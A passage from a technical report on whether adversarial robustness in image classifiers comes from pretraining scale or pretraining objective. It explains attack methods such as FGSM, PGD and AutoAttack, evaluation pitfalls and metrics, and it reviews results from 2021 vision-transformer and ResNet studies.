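# Does adversarial robustness come from the scale of pretraining or from its objective? The 2021 evidence and later tests

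## What does the question ask, and why was it open in 2021?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change, usually too slight for a person to notice, that an attacker makes to a model's input to cause a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the first examples in deep neural networks. The researchers took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, labelled correctly, and added a faint pattern computed for each one. AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical change per value was about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

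Random changes of that size have almost no effect. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise of size 0.1 to images of handwritten digits, and the noise caused no errors in a small network with two hidden layers. Smaller perturbations of about 0.058, computed against that network, made it misclassify every digit.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why tiny changes to an input can fool a network. A unit in the network multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each input by up to $\epsilon$ raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so every change moves the sum in the same direction. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the attacker can move the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528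 values, so even a tiny $\epsilon$ can change the sum a lot, while random changes mostly cancel out. The argument is exact only for linear models, but attacks based on it also fool deep networks.

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to eight steps. For a model $f$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a loss $L$ that grows as the model's answer gets worse, the attacker looks for

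$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker has done this to each input. The two can come apart completely. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, reported an ordinarily trained network with 96.0% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

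### Pretraining, fitting, and where robustness could come from

Developers often build a classifier in two stages. Pretraining on a large, broad dataset produces a feature extractor $g$, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features. A fitting step on a smaller dataset then adds a head $W$, which turns the features into an answer for one particular task:

$$f(x) = W\,g(x).$$

In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, $g$ outputs 2,048 features, so a head for a hundred classes has roughly 200,000 weights. Pretraining helps ordinary accuracy a good deal. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) report in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that pretraining on unlabelled photographs raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 98%.

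A linear probe keeps $g$ frozen and trains only $W$, while full fine-tuning updates all the weights, including those of $g$. Either method can use ordinary or adversarially perturbed inputs. Training on adversarially perturbed inputs after standard pretraining is called adversarial fine-tuning.

When an attacker adds $\delta$ to the input of a linear probe, the output changes by $W\,(g(x+\delta) - g(x))$. If the features $g$ barely change, a head $W$ with weights of moderate size can't change the output much. If the features change a lot, one head may leave the output almost the same while another amplifies the change. So robustness could come from anything that makes $g$ more stable, or from how $W$ weights the features.

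One candidate is scale, meaning the number of pretraining examples and the number of parameters. Training a bigger model on the same images is a different experiment from training the same model on more images. Another candidate is the objective, meaning what pretraining trains $g$ to do. The last is the fitting step, and there is good evidence from a neighbouring problem, one without an attacker, that it can matter a lot. Kumar and colleagues compared the two ways of fitting the same pretrained features across ten datasets. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on test images like those in the fitting data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on test images of a different kind (59% against 66%).

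Well-known models tend to differ in all of these respects at once, so comparing them reveals little about why one is more robust than another. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in January 2021, learned from 400 million image-text pairs, while the usual ResNet-50 learned from 1.28 million labelled photographs in ImageNet. Their objectives also differ, and CLIP can classify images without a fitting step.

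The same difficulty dates back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues attacked several networks, including one with about a billion parameters that had been trained without labels on some ten million images from YouTube. A linear classifier for cars on top of its frozen features failed to recognise cars after changes to the images that were hard to see. A billion parameters and training without labels are therefore not enough for robustness, but this result doesn't show whether a smaller network with the same objective would have done worse.

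### The two questions inside "objective"

People who say that robustness depends on the objective may mean either that some standard objectives give more stable features than others or that the loss has to include adversarial perturbations.

Standard pretraining objectives fall into four main families. In supervised pretraining, people label the images and the network learns to predict the labels. Contrastive pretraining needs no labels. Software makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and the network learns to give the two copies similar features and different images dissimilar ones. Masked pretraining hides part of the input, such as words in a sentence or patches of an image, and trains the model to fill it in. Image-text pretraining, the method used for CLIP, trains one encoder for images and another for text so that an image and its caption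 get similar features. To classify a new image, CLIP compares its features with those of phrases such as "cat" or "truck" and picks the closest.

None of these losses includes adversarial perturbations. Contrastive pretraining does teach $g$ to ignore certain changes to an image, but it draws those changes at random from a fixed set, while an adversarial perturbation is computed against the particular network. Whether invariance to random changes gives any protection against adversarial ones is an empirical question.

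The other meaning concerns a change to the loss itself. Standard pretraining minimises the average loss over the data, $\mathbb{E}\,[L(f(x), y)]$. Adversarial pretraining minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

$$\min_{f} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)\Big].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues argued for this second meaning early on. They pointed out that standard supervised training does not require the learned function to resist perturbations, so the training procedure has to encode that requirement somehow. They also listed pretraining among the generic remedies that did not significantly reduce vulnerability. Adding perturbed digits to one network's training cut its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The attack was a weak one-step method, and stronger attacks later broke defences of that type, but the size of the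 drop shows how much the loss can affect robustness.

Hendrycks and colleagues ran the experiment that most cleanly separates the two meanings before 2021. They pretrained on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned adversarially on CIFAR-10. When the pretraining loss included a suitable attacker, robust accuracy reached 57.4%. A network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 alone reached 45.8%, so adversarial pretraining accounts for the other 11.6 points. They reported that pretraining without an attacker did not provide substantial robustness, which means the extra images made a large difference only when the pretraining loss included an attacker.

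*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses a simplified version of the network behind language models, on data that fall into Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters. The model learns each new task from examples in its input without changing its weights, so no separate fitting step can confound the result. In this setting, standard pretraining cannot reach optimal robustness even with unlimited tasks and examples. Adversarial pretraining can, though it may lower clean accuracy. The theorem rules out only optimal robustness under standard pretraining, so scale could still improve robustness under a standard loss. Photographs also differ greatly from Gaussian clusters.

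### Worst-case changes and distribution shift

"Robustness" is also commonly used to mean robustness to distribution shift, and the two meanings are often confused. A distribution shift is a change in the kind of input, such as from photographs to sketches, that no attacker has optimised. To test robustness to such a shift, the tester measures average performance on inputs from a new source, whereas to test adversarial robustness, the tester searches for the most damaging change to each input.

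In *CLIP*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI reported that CLIP closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap", the drop from benchmark accuracy to accuracy on less tidy images. CLIP and a standard ResNet-50 both score 76% on ImageNet, but CLIP scores 35 points higher on a test set of sketches. This large gain does not, on its own, show whether CLIP can withstand an attacker who is free to adjust every pixel.

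Researchers still use the term "adversarial robustness" loosely. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times more data cut the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger cut it by 13.4%. The six "attacks" were random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, manipulated objects, image corruptions such as blur, and shifts of artistic style. None uses a model's gradients to find the most damaging change within a small perturbation budget. The results are therefore informative about distribution shift and crude tampering, but they can't be compared with robust accuracy at 8/255 and don't settle the whole question in favour of scale.

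### What Stanford's researchers concluded in August 2021

The most prominent statement of the problem in 2021 was *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), written by more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford University. It used "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Section 4.7.2, on opportunities for security, discusses adversarial examples.

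The authors had reasons to hope that scale would improve robustness. They cited a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues suggesting that a robust model needs vastly more data than an ordinary one, and two 2019 papers suggesting that unlabelled data might meet that need. Other work indicated that a robust model has to be large in some settings. Foundation models have many parameters and are trained on large amounts of data, so they seemed well placed to become robust.

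That reasoning has a gap, and much of the later evidence concerns it. Most of the cited work studies what models need when they are already being trained for robustness. Even if robustness requires a lot of data, that data may not be enough, least of all under a loss that never penalises adversarial errors. Bommasani and colleagues themselves presented the matter as a direction for research, and wrote that the models of the day, despite their scale, saw "little gains" against worst-case perturbations.

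They cited two works for the phrase "little gains," and neither was designed to measure the effect of scale. In January 2021, Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* showed that CLIP is easy to fool on CIFAR-10, but he tested only that model and didn't compare it with a smaller one. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found nonsense phrases that derail language models. One phrase, computed against a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, also worked on the 345-million version. The transfer of a single phrase shows that the larger model was vulnerable too, but not how much harder or easier it was to attack than the smaller one. "Little gains" was a fair reading of what people had seen by then, but it rested on demonstrations that big models can fail.

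Section 4.7.2 also contains a more hopeful idea about the fitting step. Applications built on a foundation model can inherit its weaknesses, so perhaps they can also inherit its strengths. Bommasani and colleagues called such a model a security "choke point" and compared it to an operating system, because it is a prime target but its provider can spend far more on defence than the developer of any single application could. If one company made $g$ robust, everyone who fitted a head to it would benefit.

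Their evidence came from *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019). Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues took a network trained adversarially on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, froze its features and fitted a new last layer for CIFAR-10 on ordinary images. The result had 17.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 0.00% when the source network had ordinary training. Some robustness therefore transferred, but adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself gave about 46%. Retraining the whole network on the new task could also remove the robustness. Because the source network had become robust through an adversarial loss, the experiment doesn't show whether standard pretraining at any scale would produce robustness that could transfer.

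These questions were still open half a year later. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) said that researchers needed to understand how to build adversarial robustness into the pretraining of foundation models and how to preserve as much of it as possible in the fine-tuned model.

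## How is robustness tested on pretrained features?

Testing whether pretraining made a model robust requires attacking it, and the result depends partly on how good the attack is. The attacker wants the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the loss $L(Wg(x+\delta),\, y)$ while $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ and every pixel value stays between black and white. Solving this exactly takes too long for a large network, so testers use search methods that find harmful perturbations but may miss worse ones. They usually let the attacker see all the weights and use them to compute gradients (how the loss changes as each pixel value changes). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends this "white-box" assumption because a developer can't count on keeping a defence secret.

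### A linear example

For a linear model the attacker's problem has an exact answer. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, every weight has size 0.001, and the budget is 1/255. Moving every value by the full budget in the harmful direction shifts the score by

$$\epsilon \|w\|_1 = \tfrac{1}{255} \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 0.59,$$

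where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' sizes. If each value moves up or down at random instead, the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

$$\epsilon \|w\|_2 = \tfrac{1}{255} \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0015.$$

The chosen perturbation is about 388 times as effective as a random one of the same size. To shift the score by 0.59 with random signs, the attacker would have to change each pixel value by 388/255, more than the whole range from black to white.

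### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, applies the same recipe to a deep network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, keeps only the sign for each pixel value, and moves every value by the full budget:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

This is the best possible attack on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. With a budget of 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s and 7s.

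In deep networks, a gradient computed at the original image can be a poor guide even a short distance away. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that an ordinary image and its FGSM version usually lie on different pieces. The networks were also significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attacker starts at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, and takes a step of size $\alpha$:

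$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ pulls back anything that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its value in the original image. The attacker repeats this for a set number of steps, often restarts from other random points, and keeps the most damaging result.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum of the loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that a network resistant to PGD will also resist any attack that uses only gradients, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist.

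In practice PGD can fail for more mundane reasons. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame the fixed step size and the usual loss, called cross-entropy. If $z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability it assigns to that class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i.$$

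When the model is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so the whole expression is close to 0 and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but it can leave PGD with no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. Any training that makes a model extremely confident can have the same effect, even if no one intended it as a defence.

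AutoAttack, their remedy, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, resuming from the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD with a different loss aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. This loss divides the gap between the right and wrong scores by another gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on it.
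3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again for nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components, and for all but one it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the full set, while its original paper had reported 31.4%.

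### Why a weak attack gives only an upper bound

An attack can show that a harmful perturbation exists, but when it fails, a better attack may still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always at least as high as the true figure:

$$R_{\text{true}}(\epsilon) \;\le\; R_{\text{measured}}(\epsilon).$$

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, ran attacks of different strengths on the same 1,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 4/255. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 67.0% accuracy on clean images, 44.5% under FGSM, 38.7% under 100-step PGD and 34.1% under AutoAttack.

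The choice of attack can also change which model looks better. Liu and colleagues tested two adversarially trained versions of a wider ResNet-50, their own and one from an earlier group. Their version led 51.8% to 51.1% under FGSM, a difference of seven images, but trailed 39.3% to 41.7% under AutoAttack.

A weak attack such as FGSM can show that a model is fragile, but it provides very little evidence that a model is robust. A model whose accuracy falls to 2% under FGSM is fragile regardless of how it performs on other tests, while one that keeps 60% may still fail under a stronger attack.

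A mathematical proof can sometimes give a lower bound on robust accuracy as well. Croce and Hein tested a handwritten-digit classifier that scored 93.96% under AutoAttack and was proven to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, so the true figure is between the two. But Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that such proofs were often infeasible even for modestly sized networks. For large pretrained models, testers usually have only the upper bound from attacks.

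AutoAttack's bound seems fairly tight when the change to each pixel value is limited. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoAttack with the best results from a large pool of other attacks on 30 robust models. On a scale where 100% means matching the best attack found for every image, AutoAttack scored above 98% on every model. The paper's own combinations of attacks did as well or better on 10 of 13 models set aside for testing, so AutoAttack had slight room for improvement. All 30 models came from work on defences, and the result may not carry over to a pretrained model with unusual gradients.

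### Masked gradients

A model has masked gradients when its gradients are useless to an attacker even though harmful perturbations exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Its attacks broke six completely and one partially. Some defences used steps with no proper gradient, such as rounding, so the attackers substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Others changed the input at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.

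Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on size still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds harmful perturbations that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

One of these signs appears in Liu and colleagues' results. The adversarially trained XCiT-L scored 55.7% under FGSM and 57.1% under 100-step PGD, although PGD is the stronger attack and should have given the lower score. Either PGD got stuck on this model or the table contains an error. AutoAttack lowered the score to 49.6%, so relying on PGD would have overstated the model's robustness by more than seven points.

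Passing all five checks doesn't rule out gradient obfuscation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers had begun to treat the checks as sufficient, although they miss some cases. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to consider why the standard attacks might fail on a particular model and to design an attack for it.

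### What each way of testing can attribute to pretraining

Even a perfect attack measures the robustness of the whole classifier, but this report is only about the part that came from pretraining. Researchers commonly test that part in four ways.

Zero-shot testing attacks an image-text model such as CLIP without any fitting. The features of the candidate phrases replace the head $W$, and the attacker alters the image so that its features are closest to those of a wrong phrase. Any robustness or fragility must then come from pretraining or from the choice of phrases. But masked and contrastive models pretrained only on images have no text features, so this test can't compare CLIP with such models.

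A linear probe works for any of them. Because $g$ stays frozen, a difference between two probes comes from the features or from how the heads use them. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, fitted two heads for CIFAR-10 to the same frozen features, one of them with a penalty on large weights. The penalty reduced the gap between the loss on ordinary images and the loss on attacked images from 0.74 to 0.46. Comparing features therefore requires fitting all the heads in the same way.

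Full fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it changes $g$ itself. Nern and colleagues took a network adversarially pretrained on CIFAR-100 and adapted it to CIFAR-10 on ordinary images. The linear probe had 42.2% robust accuracy and 70.9% clean accuracy, while the fully fine-tuned network had 3.9% and 94.2%. Testing only the fine-tuned network could have suggested that the pretraining had produced almost no robustness. With a network adversarially pretrained on ImageNet, robust accuracy was instead higher after full fine-tuning (38.4%) than with the probe (15.8%). Because the difference can go either way, testers can't apply a standard correction for the effect of fine-tuning. To credit pretraining with a fine-tuned model's robustness, they need a control, such as the same network fine-tuned in the same way from a different starting point.

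The last method leaves out the head and attacks the features directly. The attacker looks for the perturbation that moves them furthest:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2.$$

Nern and colleagues average this over many images and call the result the adversarial sensitivity score. Computing it requires no labels, and they prove that it bounds how much an attacker can increase a linear probe's loss. The score depends on the images as well as the network. Their ImageNet network scored 1.27 on ImageNet and 15.7 on CIFAR-10.

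Raw scores from different networks are hard to compare. Multiplying all of a network's features by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves the classifier's answers unchanged but makes the sensitivity score ten times higher. A network that outputs the same features for every image would get a perfect score of zero but be useless. Features can also move a long way in a direction that the head ignores.

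Linear probes trained with a fixed recipe are probably the best general tool for measuring what pretraining contributes to robustness, with zero-shot tests as a check on image-text models. Testing after full fine-tuning is more practical because it measures the robustness of the model a developer would use.

### Robust accuracy, decline ratio and attack success rate

Researchers report the outcome of an attack in several ways, and the differences matter most when the models differ in clean accuracy. If $A$ is clean accuracy and $R$ is robust accuracy at some budget, the decline ratio is the share of clean accuracy that the attack destroys:

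$$D = \frac{A - R}{A}.$$

Here are invented numbers for a large and a small model, each tested on 1,000 images:

| | Correct before attack | Correct after attack | Robust accuracy | Decline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 900 | 450 | 45% | 50% |
| Small model | 600 | 360 | 36% | 40% |

The large model has higher robust accuracy, but the small model has a better decline ratio, because the large model lost half of its correct answers under attack and the small one lost two fifths. The large model's robust accuracy is higher only because its accuracy before the attack was higher. It is the better choice for a user who wants correct answers under attack, but scale did not make its correct answers more stable.

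The decline ratio is also biased. The 600 images that the small model gets right are probably easier on average than the 900 that the large model gets right, and easy images may be harder to attack.

Attack success rate is ambiguous because, as Carlini and colleagues note, papers differ on whether the model must classify the original image correctly. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The success rate then equals the decline ratio, which is 50% for the large model and 40% for the small one. Dividing by all 1,000 images and counting the original errors as successes gives 55% and 64%, which reverses the models' ranking. Success rates also depend on the attack's goal, because forcing one particular wrong answer is harder than causing any error. On ImageNet, an error may be as minor as mistaking a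 German shepherd for a Doberman.

A test can avoid the problem by attacking only images that every model classifies correctly. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this in its PGD tests, so every model starts at 100% accuracy, and robust accuracy and decline ratio give the same ranking. However, the choice of images then depends mostly on the weakest model, so adding one poor model to the comparison could remove most of the difficult images and change every model's score.

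### Budgets, floors and norms

At a large enough perturbation budget, every model without adversarial training scores close to zero, as Hendrycks and colleagues' normally trained network did at 8/255. If a small pretrained model and a large one both score 0% at that budget, we can't tell from the test whether scale helped.

The linear example shows this floor effect. Suppose one model picks the right class by a margin of 0.1 and another by 0.3. At 1/255 the attacker can shift either margin by 0.59, so both models fail. But the first starts to fail at about 0.17/255 and the second at about 0.51/255, so the second withstands a change three times as large. At a budget of 0.25/255, only the first would fail. An ordinary image file can't store changes that small, so such a test measures the model's stability more than the danger from a doctored file.

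Testers can avoid relying on one perturbation budget by finding the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. A robustness curve then shows the share of images still classified correctly at each budget. Robust accuracy at 4/255 is the height of the curve at that budget, and the median perturbation size is the budget at which the curve falls to half. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) gives these two measures as an example of incompatible criteria that make published attacks hard to compare.

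Curves for different models can cross, so their ranking can depend on the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet-152, trained against perturbations of up to 4/255 and 16/255 respectively. The first led 46.7% to 41.0% at 4/255, but the second was ahead at 8/255. They also say differing budgets explain why one group found Transformers (networks first popular for language) more robust than convolutional networks such as ResNet, while another found no advantage. Scionis and colleagues found that all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking as the budget varied.

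Robustness scores also depend on the norm used to measure a perturbation's size. Besides the largest change to any single value, researchers often use the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Common budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for the largest change and 0.5 for the $\ell_2$ norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of 1.74, more than three times the usual limit. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, however, lets the attacker change a single value by 127 brightness steps instead of eight. Each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids, so a score under one can't substitute for a score under the other.

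Results from unbounded attacks are even harder to compare. With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace a cat with a truck, so any classifier should fail every time. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise testers to report how large a change an unbounded attack needed, since its success rate is not very informative. Other tests, such as Zimmerli's on 36 vision models, share no budget with PGD. If such tests succeed 20% of the time and PGD at 8/255 succeeds 100%, the average of 60% mainly reflects how many tests of each kind someone ran.

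Enlarging images before an attack can also give the attacker more freedom. Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256 before feeding them to their ImageNet network. At the same nominal budget, an attacker who perturbs the enlarged image controls 64 times as many values as one who perturbs the original.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Wang and colleagues rank models against each other only when the task, norm, budget, attack settings, test images and scoring rule are all the same. They let architecture and training differ, which suits their purpose, but a test of what pretraining contributes has to be stricter. It should hold fixed:

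- the task, the set of classes and the test images
- the norm, the image resolution at which the attacker works, and a range of budgets that includes some where the models score well above zero
- the attack, including its loss, number of steps and restarts, with extra checks for masked gradients
- the fitting method and its settings, or the absence of fitting
- the measure of success, with clean accuracy reported beside it
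- everything about pretraining except the one factor under study, whether that is the number of examples, the number of parameters or the objective

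## Do larger pretraining datasets and larger models resist attack better?

In March 2021, two research groups reached opposite conclusions about whether pretraining on larger datasets improves robustness to adversarial perturbations. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, concluded that it does. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, concluded that it brings no significant improvement. Both groups studied the vision transformer (ViT), then a new kind of image network. A ViT cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. A convolutional network such as ResNet slides small filters across the image instead.

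### Eight networks, each with three pretraining datasets

Bhojanapalli and colleagues used networks that other researchers had pretrained on one of three collections of labelled images, ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) or JFT-300M (300 million), and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Each architecture therefore came in three versions with the same number of parameters and the same fine-tuning dataset, which makes comparing them much fairer than comparing CLIP with a ResNet-50.

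Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images. The attacker had access to the weights and could change each pixel value by up to one brightness level (1/255), in eight steps of an eighth of a level each. In the table below, the middle three columns give robust accuracy for each pretraining dataset, and the last gives clean accuracy for the smallest and largest datasets.

| Network | Parameters | 1.3M images | 12.8M images | 300M images | Clean accuracy |
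|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86M | 14.3% | 10.3% | 5.4% | 77.8% → 85.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 86M | 17.2% | 15.9% | 9.5% | 73.0% → 81.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307M | 13.0% | 16.2% | 19.7% | 75.4% → 86.4% |
| ViT-L/32 | 307M | 16.0% | 24.7% | 17.6% | 71.5% → 86.7% |
| ResNet-101x1 | 45M | 2.0% | 10.5% | 8.1% | 77.4% → 82.2% |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207M | 4.8% | 13.0% | 13.4% | 80.6% → 83.9% |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401M | 7.3% | 14.4% | 19.5% | 80.2% → 86.1% |
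| ResNet-152x4 | 965M | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.9% | 80.0% → 86.1% |

The number after the slash in a ViT's name is the width of its patches in pixels. The number after the "x" in a ResNet's name multiplies the number of channels in each layer, which makes the network wider.

These results only partly support the conclusion that more data helps. ViT-L/16 and the three larger ResNets improved with each increase in dataset size. ViT-L/32 and ResNet-101x1 did best with the middle dataset. Both versions of ViT-B got worse with each increase, and ViT-B/16 lost more than 60% of its robust accuracy between the smallest dataset and the largest. Average robust accuracy over all eight networks rose from 10.6% to 14.9% with the first, tenfold increase in data, then fell to 13.9% with the second, which was more than twentyfold.

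Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. If a network's robust accuracy is $p$, testing it on 1,000 images gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{1000}}.$$

The standard error for ViT-B/16 is 1.1 percentage points at 14.3% and 0.7 at 5.4%. If we treat the two measurements as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the fall of 8.9 points is almost seven standard errors. The rise for ResNet-152x4 is nearly five. The steps from 13.0% to 13.4% for ResNet-50x3 and from 17.2% to 15.9% for ViT-B/32 are well within the noise. ViT-L/32's overall change, from 16.0% to 17.6%, is about one standard error. Between the smallest dataset and the largest, five networks clearly gained, two clearly lost and one stayed about the same.

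The standard error measures only the variation from the choice of test images. Each figure in the table comes from a single trained network, and another training run with a different random start might score differently. The datasets also differ in their photographs and sets of labels, as well as in size.

The attack turned 87% of ResNet-152x4's correct answers into wrong ones after pretraining on the smallest dataset and 79% after the largest. Its correct answers became somewhat more stable, so higher clean accuracy doesn't explain the gains. For ViT-B/16, this share, called the decline ratio, rose from 82% to 94%. ViT-L/32's robust accuracy rose slightly overall, but its decline ratio got slightly worse, from 78% to 80%.

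### Larger networks needed more data

In the same table, the effect of model size depends on the dataset. With 1.3 million images, the ViTs with 307 million parameters were no more robust than those with 86 million. With 300 million images, the larger ViTs were much more robust, and among the versions with small patches they scored 19.7% against 5.4% for the smaller ViTs.

Size helped the ResNets with every dataset. ResNet-101x3 has the same number of layers as ResNet-101x1 but is three times as wide and has nine times as many parameters. It led by 5.3 points with the smallest dataset, 3.9 with the middle one and 11.4 with the largest. But the benefit seems to level off. ResNet-152x4 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-101x3 and did no better after pretraining on 300 million images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues noted diminishing returns beyond about 300 million parameters.

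Patch size could matter as much as some of these changes in scale. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 have about the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, was three to six points more robust with every dataset.

### How mild the attack was

A change of one brightness level, the smallest an ordinary image file can store, still left every network below 25% accuracy. The usual budget on ImageNet, 4/255, is four times as large. But the attack was stronger than its size suggests, because most of these networks take images of 384 by 384 pixels. This let the attacker change about 442,000 values, almost three times as many as in a 224 by 224 image.

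The search was fairly weak. Its eight steps of an eighth of a level add up to exactly one level, the full budget, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if the gradient keeps the same sign at every step. A stronger attack would probably have lowered all the scores.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested the models with FGSM. After pretraining on 300 million images, ResNet-152x4 scored 52.7% and ViT-L/16 scored 43.2%. Under PGD, the ResNet's large lead disappeared, with scores of 17.9% and 19.7% respectively. The decline of ViT-B/16 also appears under FGSM, where its score fell from 30.6% with the smallest dataset to 22.9% with the largest.

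The same networks handled distribution shift much better with more pretraining data. ImageNet-R is a test set of paintings, embroidery and other artistic versions of ImageNet's classes. ViT-B/16 classified 21.9% of these images correctly after pretraining on 1.3 million images and 53.0% after 300 million. With the same increase in data, its accuracy under PGD fell from 14.3% to 5.4%. ImageNet-R would therefore have been a misleading stand-in for adversarial robustness here, because the two measures moved in opposite directions.

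### Pretraining on up to 940 million images without a gain

Shao and colleagues collected publicly available networks, each tuned by its own developers, and attacked them with both 40-step PGD and AutoAttack. Their attack budgets ranged from 0.001 to 0.01 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or from about a quarter of one brightness level to about two and a half levels. At the largest budget, AutoAttack reduced every network in the main comparison to 0.1% accuracy or less, so differences between the networks appear only at smaller budgets.

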